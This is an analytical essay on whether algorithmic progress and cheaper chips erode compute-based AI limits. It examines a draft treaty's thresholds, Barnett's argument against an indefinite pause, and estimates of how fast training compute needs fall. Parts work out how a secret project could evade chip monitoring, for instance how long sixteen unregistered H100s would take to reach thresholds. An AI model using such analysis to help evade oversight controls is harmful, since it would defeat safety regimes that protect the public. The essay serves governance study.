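# Falling compute costs and algorithmic progress as threats to lasting enforcement of AI limits

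## The argument that limits on AI cannot last

Most serious proposals to limit artificial intelligence would do so by limiting computing. Developers build the most capable AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. Governments could therefore start by monitoring the chips to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model. But each year, developers need less computing to achieve a given ability, and computing gets cheaper. A rule that now applies to a handful of companies with vast data centres might eventually have to apply to university departments, and then to anyone with a good desktop computer. Some critics infer that a lasting limit would require surveillance on a scale no free society should accept. On a stronger version of the argument, no human institution could maintain the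 limit, and a superhuman AI would have to enforce it.

### Training compute, thresholds and chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these parameters step by step while working through data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

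FLOP measure an amount of computation. Hardware speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, which can do 989 trillion operations a second in a standard sixteen-bit number format. Slow hardware can perform any amount of training compute given enough time, so a limit on training usually comes with a limit on how much hardware anyone may run unobserved. Either limit sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or hardware above which authorities monitor, license or forbid AI work.

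Such a limit exists to keep everyone below some dangerous capability level. It uses compute as a stand-in for capability because nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three practical advantages of compute for this purpose: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse chips to particular buyers, and regulators can count operations. Algorithms and data have none of these properties to the same degree. For example, a good training method can be sent by email.

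Two legal thresholds are mild versions of the idea. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule banned any training, and both relied, as Ansari points out, on figures that developers supplied themselves. Ansari also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to control through hardware, and adds that chips that securely metered their own use would take between 18 months and 4 years to develop and roughly 4 more years to spread, while the concentration of chipmaking that would let governments require them is declining.

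### One concrete regime

To see what erosion would do to an actual ban, it helps to have one on the table. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, supply a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) to end in human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition, police themselves and each other, and press everyone else to join. No government has taken this up, and the draft's own text concedes that the political will does not exist. Its main numbers are these:

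| What someone wants to do | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Train a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring, approved methods only |
| Train a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Train an existing model further | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keep AI chips together or linked by fast connections | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in registered, monitored facilities |

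The chip rule is meant to make the training rules enforceable. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a faster eight-bit format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an unregistered cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is forbidden. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident.

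The 10^24 FLOP threshold is a little below the training compute developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold. Many of them are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. No treaty can recall those models, so there is a separate, lower cap on training existing models further.

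Monitoring chips is feasible now because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The draft would require new chips to be tracked from the factory onwards and each country to gather its existing clusters within 120 days.

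The plan also restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about these restrictions but regard them as necessary because of algorithmic progress, which they estimate cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, keeping the same assurance would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to about two after the next. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. They doubt that monitoring those computers would be feasible and are sure it would be undesirable.

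The ban's drafters accept that it would weaken if research continued, and they rely on stopping the research to keep it effective. The treaty is meant to last until the danger has passed, potentially for decades.

### Matthew Barnett's argument

The best-known statement of the opposite view is Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, written for an Effective Altruism Forum debate on whether to pause AI development. (Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, is a different person.) Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI, meaning systems that can cheaply automate nearly all intellectual work, by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought such a delay would probably do more harm than good. Enforcement was one of several objections he raised, along with the loss of prosperity and medical progress.

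Written out as premises, and carried one step further than he took it, the argument goes like this:

1. The training compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling.
2. Hardware keeps getting cheaper and more widely held.
3. Once one dangerous model exists, others can get its abilities cheaply.
4. Below some size, inspectors cannot find forbidden projects by tolerable means.
5. Nobody can stop the fall at its source.

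According to this argument, a lasting limit on AI needs ever more intrusive monitoring. The limit must also last indefinitely, so only an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, could enforce it.

   *So a lasting limit ends with enforcement in the hands of an AI.*

The first two premises cover algorithmic and hardware progress. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of H100-equivalents that a forbidden project needs. Hardware progress makes each H100-equivalent cheaper, smaller and more power-efficient, so that more people can own one and there are fewer outward signs of it. Premise 4 adds the enforcement breaking point, the project size below which an enforcement measure stops working. The limit fails when the size needed for a dangerous project falls to that point. If a dangerous project today is *R* times larger than the smallest one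 inspectors can find, and the size needed falls by a factor *a* each year, the limit holds for log *R* / log *a* years. With a threefold yearly fall, a thousandfold margin lasts a little over six years and a millionfold margin lasts less than thirteen, which is why people who accept the first five premises are seldom impressed by proposals to tighten a threshold or hire more inspectors.

For premise 1, Matthew Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the training compute needed for a fixed performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. He also considered where the decline might end. From a middle estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he reckoned that about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023, should eventually suffice to train a human-level AI. He saw little reason to treat the brain as the lower bound,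 since it runs on 12 watts, weighs 1.4 kilograms and did not evolve to be cheap to manufacture.

His figure of 10^24 is also the threshold above which the draft treaty forbids training. Dozens of models had crossed it by mid-2025, and none could cheaply automate nearly all intellectual work, so the figure only makes sense as a claim about what better methods will eventually make possible. The argument therefore depends heavily on timing, and although the brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, it gives no indication of how long researchers will take to achieve it.

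The essay contains only part of Premise 3. It notes that a finished system could be copied cheaply and might fit on consumer devices. Others have since added distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The premise matters because it does not depend on slow trends. A single theft or release could give others in a day what would otherwise take years of algorithmic progress to achieve.

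He defended premise 5 by arguing that algorithmic progress comes largely from small efforts, such as experiments inside AI companies and ideas that researchers post online, so stopping it would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He also compared AI limits to efforts against tax havens. Governments broadly agree that tax havens hurt them and have repeatedly tried to get rid of them, but the havens persist because a country gains by defecting, and it would gain far more by defecting on advanced AI. This is a fair reason to expect cheating, but a weaker reason to think that cheating must succeed, because advanced AI, unlike a tax haven, depends on rare machinery from a single Dutch supplier.

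Premise 6 has two versions that are easy to confuse. Matthew Barnett forecast that a temporary pause would tend to become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe and because unused computing power builds up during a long pause, which makes lifting the pause look dangerous. He cited Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months but became part of a full phase-out. The argument for AI enforcement depends on the stronger claim that a limit is worth having only if it lasts forever. Someone could accept Barnett's forecast without accepting this claim.

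Premise 7 is not from his essay, which ends with the conclusion, which he called uncertain, that holding a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Someone who agrees with him about human enforcement but still believes the limit must hold is left with that last step.

### How long a tenfold price rise lasts

In the essay's one worked example, which covers only hardware, an international ban makes computer hardware ten times as expensive to produce. (Matthew Barnett wrote of a 1000 percent increase, which is strictly an elevenfold price, but this adds only a few months.) The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Undoing a tenfold rise takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings, so at that rate hardware would return to its pre-ban price in about seven to ten years.

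Including his own figure for algorithmic progress shortens this time drastically. If the computing needed halves every nine months while its price halves every two to three years, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls tenfold in just under two years. This estimate is only as accurate as the nine-month figure, which was measured on image recognition.

The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that prices would keep falling at the historical pace after the product was banned, when that pace came from an industry selling ever more chips to willing buyers. Premise 5 disputes that a ban would slow that industry, so the example presupposes the premise and cannot support it. The example also only returns prices to their earlier level, at which only rich companies and states could afford the largest training runs. Prices would have to fall much further before a small group could afford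 one. Finally, the draft treaty does not work through price. Seventeen unregistered H100s would violate it whatever they cost. Lower prices matter to that kind of regime indirectly, because they let more people own that many chips.

### An older version of the thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, made this argument as a joke long before anyone proposed registering chips. He called it Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to a page of quotations headed *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by a point every year and a half. Taken literally, this is a slow decline of 15 points in about 22 years. But because IQ scores follow a bell curve, lowering the minimum from 145 to 130 raises the share of people who meet it from about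 one in 740 to one in 44. A steady fall in the minimum therefore produces a much faster rise in the number of people an enforcer has to worry about.

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the better the hardware, the less a builder needs to understand intelligence to create AI. His extreme example was natural selection, which produced human minds with immense brute force and no understanding. He would not rely on controls over supercomputers to keep AI from ever being built, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He added that nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI was already in everyone's wristwatch and dishwasher.

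Enforcement has since looked easier than Yudkowsky expected in 2008, because frontier training turned out to need thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could look for these chips much as they look for uranium. According to the argument from falling costs, this is temporary, and every household will eventually have the computing power to train a dangerous system, as he had warned. Yet by 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. That position is consistent with expecting limits to fail eventually, because they can still be worth imposing if the delay is valuable enough.

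### Dearer, more intrusive, impossible

People who say that limits on AI cannot last may mean that enforcement will become more expensive, more intrusive, or impossible. Matthew Barnett explicitly left open whether his objection should be read as showing that an indefinite pause is infeasible or that attempting one would be terrible. He thought it counted against the pause either way, but the difference matters a good deal for deciding what to do.

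The first two premises almost directly imply that enforcement will become more expensive. Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, wrote that a pause becomes harder to enforce as training hardware becomes cheap and small. More sites could then host a forbidden project, so inspectors would have to check more of them. But states pay for large inspection systems when they care enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, with some 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Rising enforcement costs are only a reason to weigh that expense against the benefits.

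How intrusive enforcement is depends on whom the inspectors visit. A register of data centres affects a few companies. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends a newer plan for the United States and China to track each other's chips against readers who had called it a "global panopticon". His defence looks right for specialised chips in large clusters. The readers' objection becomes stronger once inspections extend to computers that people keep at home, or once research restrictions limit what scientists may read and publish. Restrictions on research can come early. Under the draft treaty, officials would interview researchers from the start, though Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

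The claim that lasting limits are impossible needs the most support. *Pause For Thought*, Alexander's earlier summary of the 2023 debate, comes close to making it. Once people can train a dangerous AI on any computer, it argues, governments must ban computing altogether, restrict the permitted machines to something closer to punch-card technology, or give in. Alexander still thought a total stop might delay AI by a few decades, and guessed that restricting everyone's access to computing could move the arrival of transformative AI from about 2040 to 2070 at the latest. He also thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work, and even voters who dislike AI would drop the ban once it threatened their laptops. He thus started from much the same trends as Matthew Barnett but expected a different outcome, in which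 the limit becomes so intrusive that people abandon it before it takes away anyone's freedom.

Whether enforcement counts as impossible depends on how many violations are tolerable. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb, but most people still judge it a success because so many other countries went without. Scher and colleagues hold superintelligence to a stricter standard, under which even one breakout anywhere is unacceptable. By that standard, an inspectorate that catches 99 projects in 100 has failed, and premise 4 starts to apply while most violators are still easy to find. If the harm is easier to recover from, as with a model that helps with cyberattacks, an imperfect limit may stay useful for many years after its first failure.

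## How fast the computing needed to train a given AI falls

Premise 1 is that the training compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, but how long a limit lasts depends on how fast it falls. The nine-month halving time that Matthew Barnett cited for image recognition has a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Most proposed limits concern language models, for which researchers have since measured falls of between 1.6-fold and 60-fold a year. A thousandfold safety margin would last almost fifteen years at the low rate and about twenty months at the high rate. Much of this spread arises because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

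### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with one recipe (the same methods and the same kind of data) and changes only the amount of compute. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, the models lie close to a rising straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute buys about the same improvement. A better recipe moves the line to the left. Each level of capability then takes less compute, and the factor by which the requirement shrinks is the efficiency gain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) with this formula:

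   *effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute*

Algorithmic progress, a term that covers better training data as well as better algorithms, reduces the computing needed to train a given AI. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could train a model that used to take 10^25 FLOP while staying within the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. A leading company would normally use the gain to build a more capable model, but a violator could use it to train the same model with fewer chips.

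There are two ways to measure this fall. One is to pick a test score, list the models that reach it in order of release, and mark each one that took less training compute than all those before it. The slope of a line through the marked models gives the yearly fall. This method is easy to understand, but the line often rests on a handful of models, so one bad estimate can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

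The other way is to fit an equation that links performance, compute and release date across many models, and then calculate how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance a year later. This uses more of the data, but the estimate will be wrong if the equation is wrong. Both methods also need training compute figures, which companies often keep secret, and tests that stay informative for years, which are rare because models soon get nearly everything right.

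### The eight-month halving

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and in an older collection of text, the Penn Treebank. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

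   *L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To bring in progress, they assumed that a model published in year *Y* performs as if it were larger, and had more text, than it really did:

   *effective N = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))*
   *effective D = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))*

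*Y₀* is a reference year, and *n* and *d* are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and text. Effective parameters double every ln 2 / *n* years and effective text every ln 2 / *d* years. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (*n* + *d*) years.

The estimated halving time for the compute needed was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study, and the draft treaty's threefold rate is close to the central estimate. The 95 percent interval was probably too narrow. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* widened it to about 2 to 22 months, or a 1.5-fold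 to 64-fold fall each year.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their analysis. Compute and methods improved together over the period, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Their equation also doesn't separate gains from better text from gains from better use of text. Projected from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they observed nothing close to that between any two models in their data. They also reported no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones. Yet premise 1 has to include something like that claim if dangerous training is ever to move onto home computers.

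### Estimates from newer models

The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Newer estimates of how fast the computing needed falls reflect some of this work, and they are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. It assumes that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* measures how much capability rises with log compute and *b* measures the quality of the training recipe. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297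 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the estimate of *k* rests on only twelve models. The first two Llama families gave yearly reductions by factors of five and four, the third gave a factor of twenty, and the full range of estimates ran from 1 to 50.

In December 2025 Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher tracked the record-holders at a series of score levels from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten tests. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most. Rates at individual levels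 ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make a fast rate of decline believable. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, about one-eleventh as much, though it cost more to run because it wrote far more text per answer.

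One critic objected that the result was driven by two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which have a reputation for making up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute. If a wasteful model is the first to reach a score, any competent model that follows looks like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is the safer figure, because removing two models changed the average so much. The critic's forecast for the following year was about 13-fold, not far from Scher's, although the critic thought that this kind of measurement overstates real progress.

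After reviewing this work in February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a best guess that the computing needed to train a given AI falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Publications since then have mostly reused existing estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, includes no later overall estimate.

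Another estimate of about three times a year is for the cost of inference, so it doesn't directly support the 2024 result for training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked what it costs to run models through standard tests and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about threefold a year after the paper limited the comparison to open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The price fell much faster at high scores (31-fold before those adjustments) than at low ones (1.7-fold). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match between the training and inference figures as agreement and pools them. That seems too generous, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, so the two costs can move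 in opposite directions. The inference figure is relevant to someone who already has a dangerous model.

### Catching up with a leader

Scher measured catch-up algorithmic progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because a direct test would have required training a model with 2012 methods on 2023 levels of compute, which nobody did.

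Catch-up progress matters more to an enforcer, who is trying to keep one fixed level of capability out of reach. Whether a small group can reach that level does not depend on how far the best-equipped laboratory could get with the same methods. Catch-up can also be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs.

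However, these advantages depend on having a leader to copy. If a ban works, nobody has trained a model at the dangerous capability level, so there is no such model to copy. Existing models would still help a violator match them, and perhaps go somewhat further. But a catch-up rate measured in an open race probably overstates how fast a secret project would get from there to the dangerous level. That rate is more applicable when a limit is imposed after someone has trained a dangerous model, or when a licensed project is allowed to exceed the limit that binds everyone else.

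### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that more closely match the tasks people test. Millidge bases this on experience, with little systematic evidence, and suggests testing it by training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

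In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small-scale tests of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the 44-fold total from multiplying the separate gains.

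Part of the data gain may come from how developers used the text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with modern copies and notes that OpenAI probably ran the same text through the model ten times or more. Given enough fresh text, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 using far less computing, even if the writing had been no better. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, cut the computing needed by a factor of two to four.

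Better public data helps small violators because anyone can download it. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste. The data that companies pay for would be harder for a violator to get. According to Millidge, two labelling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI companies whose models learn from examples written by doctors, scientists and other experts. A secret project could hardly hire experts on that scale without attracting attention, so it would have to steal such data or generate it with an existing model.

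### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain component by component. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

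They found the missing gains when they varied the size of the training runs. The Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and underlies today's language models, improves faster than the LSTM as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. The first version of the paper reports an efficiency gain of 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The revised version reports 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of 2023 budgets, the total gain is 3,360-fold. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and amount of text, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the totals depend on extending a line across five orders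 of magnitude.

This means the eight-month halving can reflect larger scale as well as new algorithms. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only scales it up, with no new ideas. If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, the 2024 study's method would show a further tenfold algorithmic progress, or nearly 40 percent a year, even though the algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a particular type of modern Transformer. As developers scale it up, its efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

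Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text, improvements to the core learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He separately counts handling longer texts, tuning software to particular chips, better data, and new kinds of training that add abilities rather than just reducing the computing needed for old ones. He checks his estimate against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of roughly 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for software tuning and 8 for data. The split is a guess made to fit the total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent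 Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that their study stopped at 2023 and that the later techniques do matter.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones. That should only partly reassure an enforcer. If a new method steepens the line relating capability to compute, the compute needed for any fixed capability drops once, when the method arrives, then stays level until the next one. The drop is largest for the most demanding capabilities, because the old and new lines are furthest apart there. An enforcer should therefore expect years of little change broken by sudden large falls, which are harder to plan for than a steady decline.

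A hidden cluster could also exceed the scale of these experiments. Sixteen unregistered H100s would get through 10^18 FLOP, more than the largest LSTM run, in about a minute. In about ten days they would reach the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. Dependence on scale therefore gives more protection against someone with a home computer than against a violator with a rack of AI chips. Even that protection could weaken, since today's methods suit large runs partly because companies pay for large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers facing a long-term compute shortage might learn to use small runs better, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

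### Unequal developers and flattering tests

The 2024 study treated all developers at a given date as equally good, which they were not. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the study, reports that Parker Whitfill argued this could bias the result in either direction and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Gaps in efficiency between developers can be larger than several years of average progress. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one reader compared Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind, with two openly documented model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes thought that DeepMind's huge collection of scanned books might explain the difference. A record for low training compute shows what the most efficient team can do. A secret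 group with less skill and only public data would need more compute, and might be years behind.

Test scores can also rise faster than ability. Developers train newer models on material that resembles the tests, and the tests now cover skills, such as using software tools, that nobody tried to teach older models. This makes the older models look worse than they were and the yearly fall in required computing look steeper. A violator who needs broad, reliable competence will therefore get a less capable model than one would expect from its test scores, but a violator who needs a single dangerous skill can choose training data for that skill, just as companies choose theirs for tests.

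Progress also differs a lot from task to task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores models reach after post-training, for a given amount of pre-training compute, stayed fairly stable over time on four of six tasks. This seems inconsistent with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for those tasks. A regulator estimating when a particular threshold will become too high should therefore measure the dangerous skill itself, because an average over unrelated tests could put the date much too early or too late.

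### Which rate applies to a small project

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, using fixed data and eight H100s. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see where the savings came from. Gundlach calculates that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold with better data included. Some of the tricks work only at one model size, and the contest's founder does not expect all of them to carry over to larger models.

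| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Stated range | Years to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small runs, fixed data | 1.6× | none | 14.5 |
| Patel and Han | Small runs, better data and recipes | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 15.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, extended from experiments | 2.1× | none | 9.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 7.0 |
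| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many tests | 6× | 1–50× | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, all training included | 10× | 2–50× | 3.0 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 2–200× (for Scher's forecast of 20×) | 2.5 |

The small-run figures are probably too low for a violator with sixteen chips. They leave out post-training, which has produced many of the gains of the past two years, and they come from runs that such a cluster would finish within about ten minutes. The catch-up figures are probably too high for a ban that holds, because they come from a race in which followers could learn from leaders and train for the tests. For a secret project under such a ban, a reasonable working range is a two- to tenfold fall each year, or a thousandfold fall in three to ten years. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, the higher figures become more relevant.

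Premise 1 also includes the claim that the compute needed will *keep* falling, which past measurements cannot establish. Some sources of progress have clear limits. Software cannot use more than 100 percent of a chip's speed, and most of the public text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, which developers can filter only so many times. However, Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in the years after the Transformer appeared, and Gundlach thinks that small training runs could become several orders of magnitude more efficient before progress levels off. AI systems may also take over part of the work of finding improvements. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past data improvements were of a kind that automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and measuring the results. Many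 such trials need only small models, so a violator could run them too.

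## Cheaper chips, wider ownership and the lowest possible cost

Premise 2 is that hardware keeps getting cheaper and more widely held. Hardware is getting cheaper, though the price of computing falls much more slowly than the compute needed to train a given AI. The claim about wider ownership is only partly true, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing very fast but a few companies own a rising share of it.

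### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3-fold a year. This fits Matthew Barnett's example, in which prices halve every two to three years.

Chip performance per dollar has grown faster lately. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars, and found that this ratio rose 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the improvement would cancel Matthew Barnett's tenfold price rise in less than six years.

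Three years is a short time to measure a trend, and this growth was uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. A dollar spent on H100s bought only about 25 percent more speed at the end of 2025 than in early 2023. Nearly all of the improvement came from new designs, so it would mostly end if chipmakers stopped introducing them.

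Chipmakers have also nearly used up the speed they can gain by using fewer bits for each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times faster. AI developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones, and there is little or no room to go further. Epoch AI's 49 percent figure excludes this gain, so it will not show a slowdown when the gain ends.

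The price of AI computing rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent increase in the cost of renting an H100, and Digital Today gave the underlying figures of $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) said that many servers with Nvidia's chips would cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because memory had become expensive. A 15 percent rise cancels four to six months of normal improvement in price-performance, and the rise in rents cancels ten to fourteen.

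Shortages like this can interrupt the trend for a year or so, but they are a poor guide to prices under a ban. Rents rose because AI companies wanted more chips than the factories could make, and a ban on large training runs would remove part of that demand. Companies with idle chips might sell them cheaply, which would help a violator unless the authorities had already registered the chips.

### A growing stock in fewer hands

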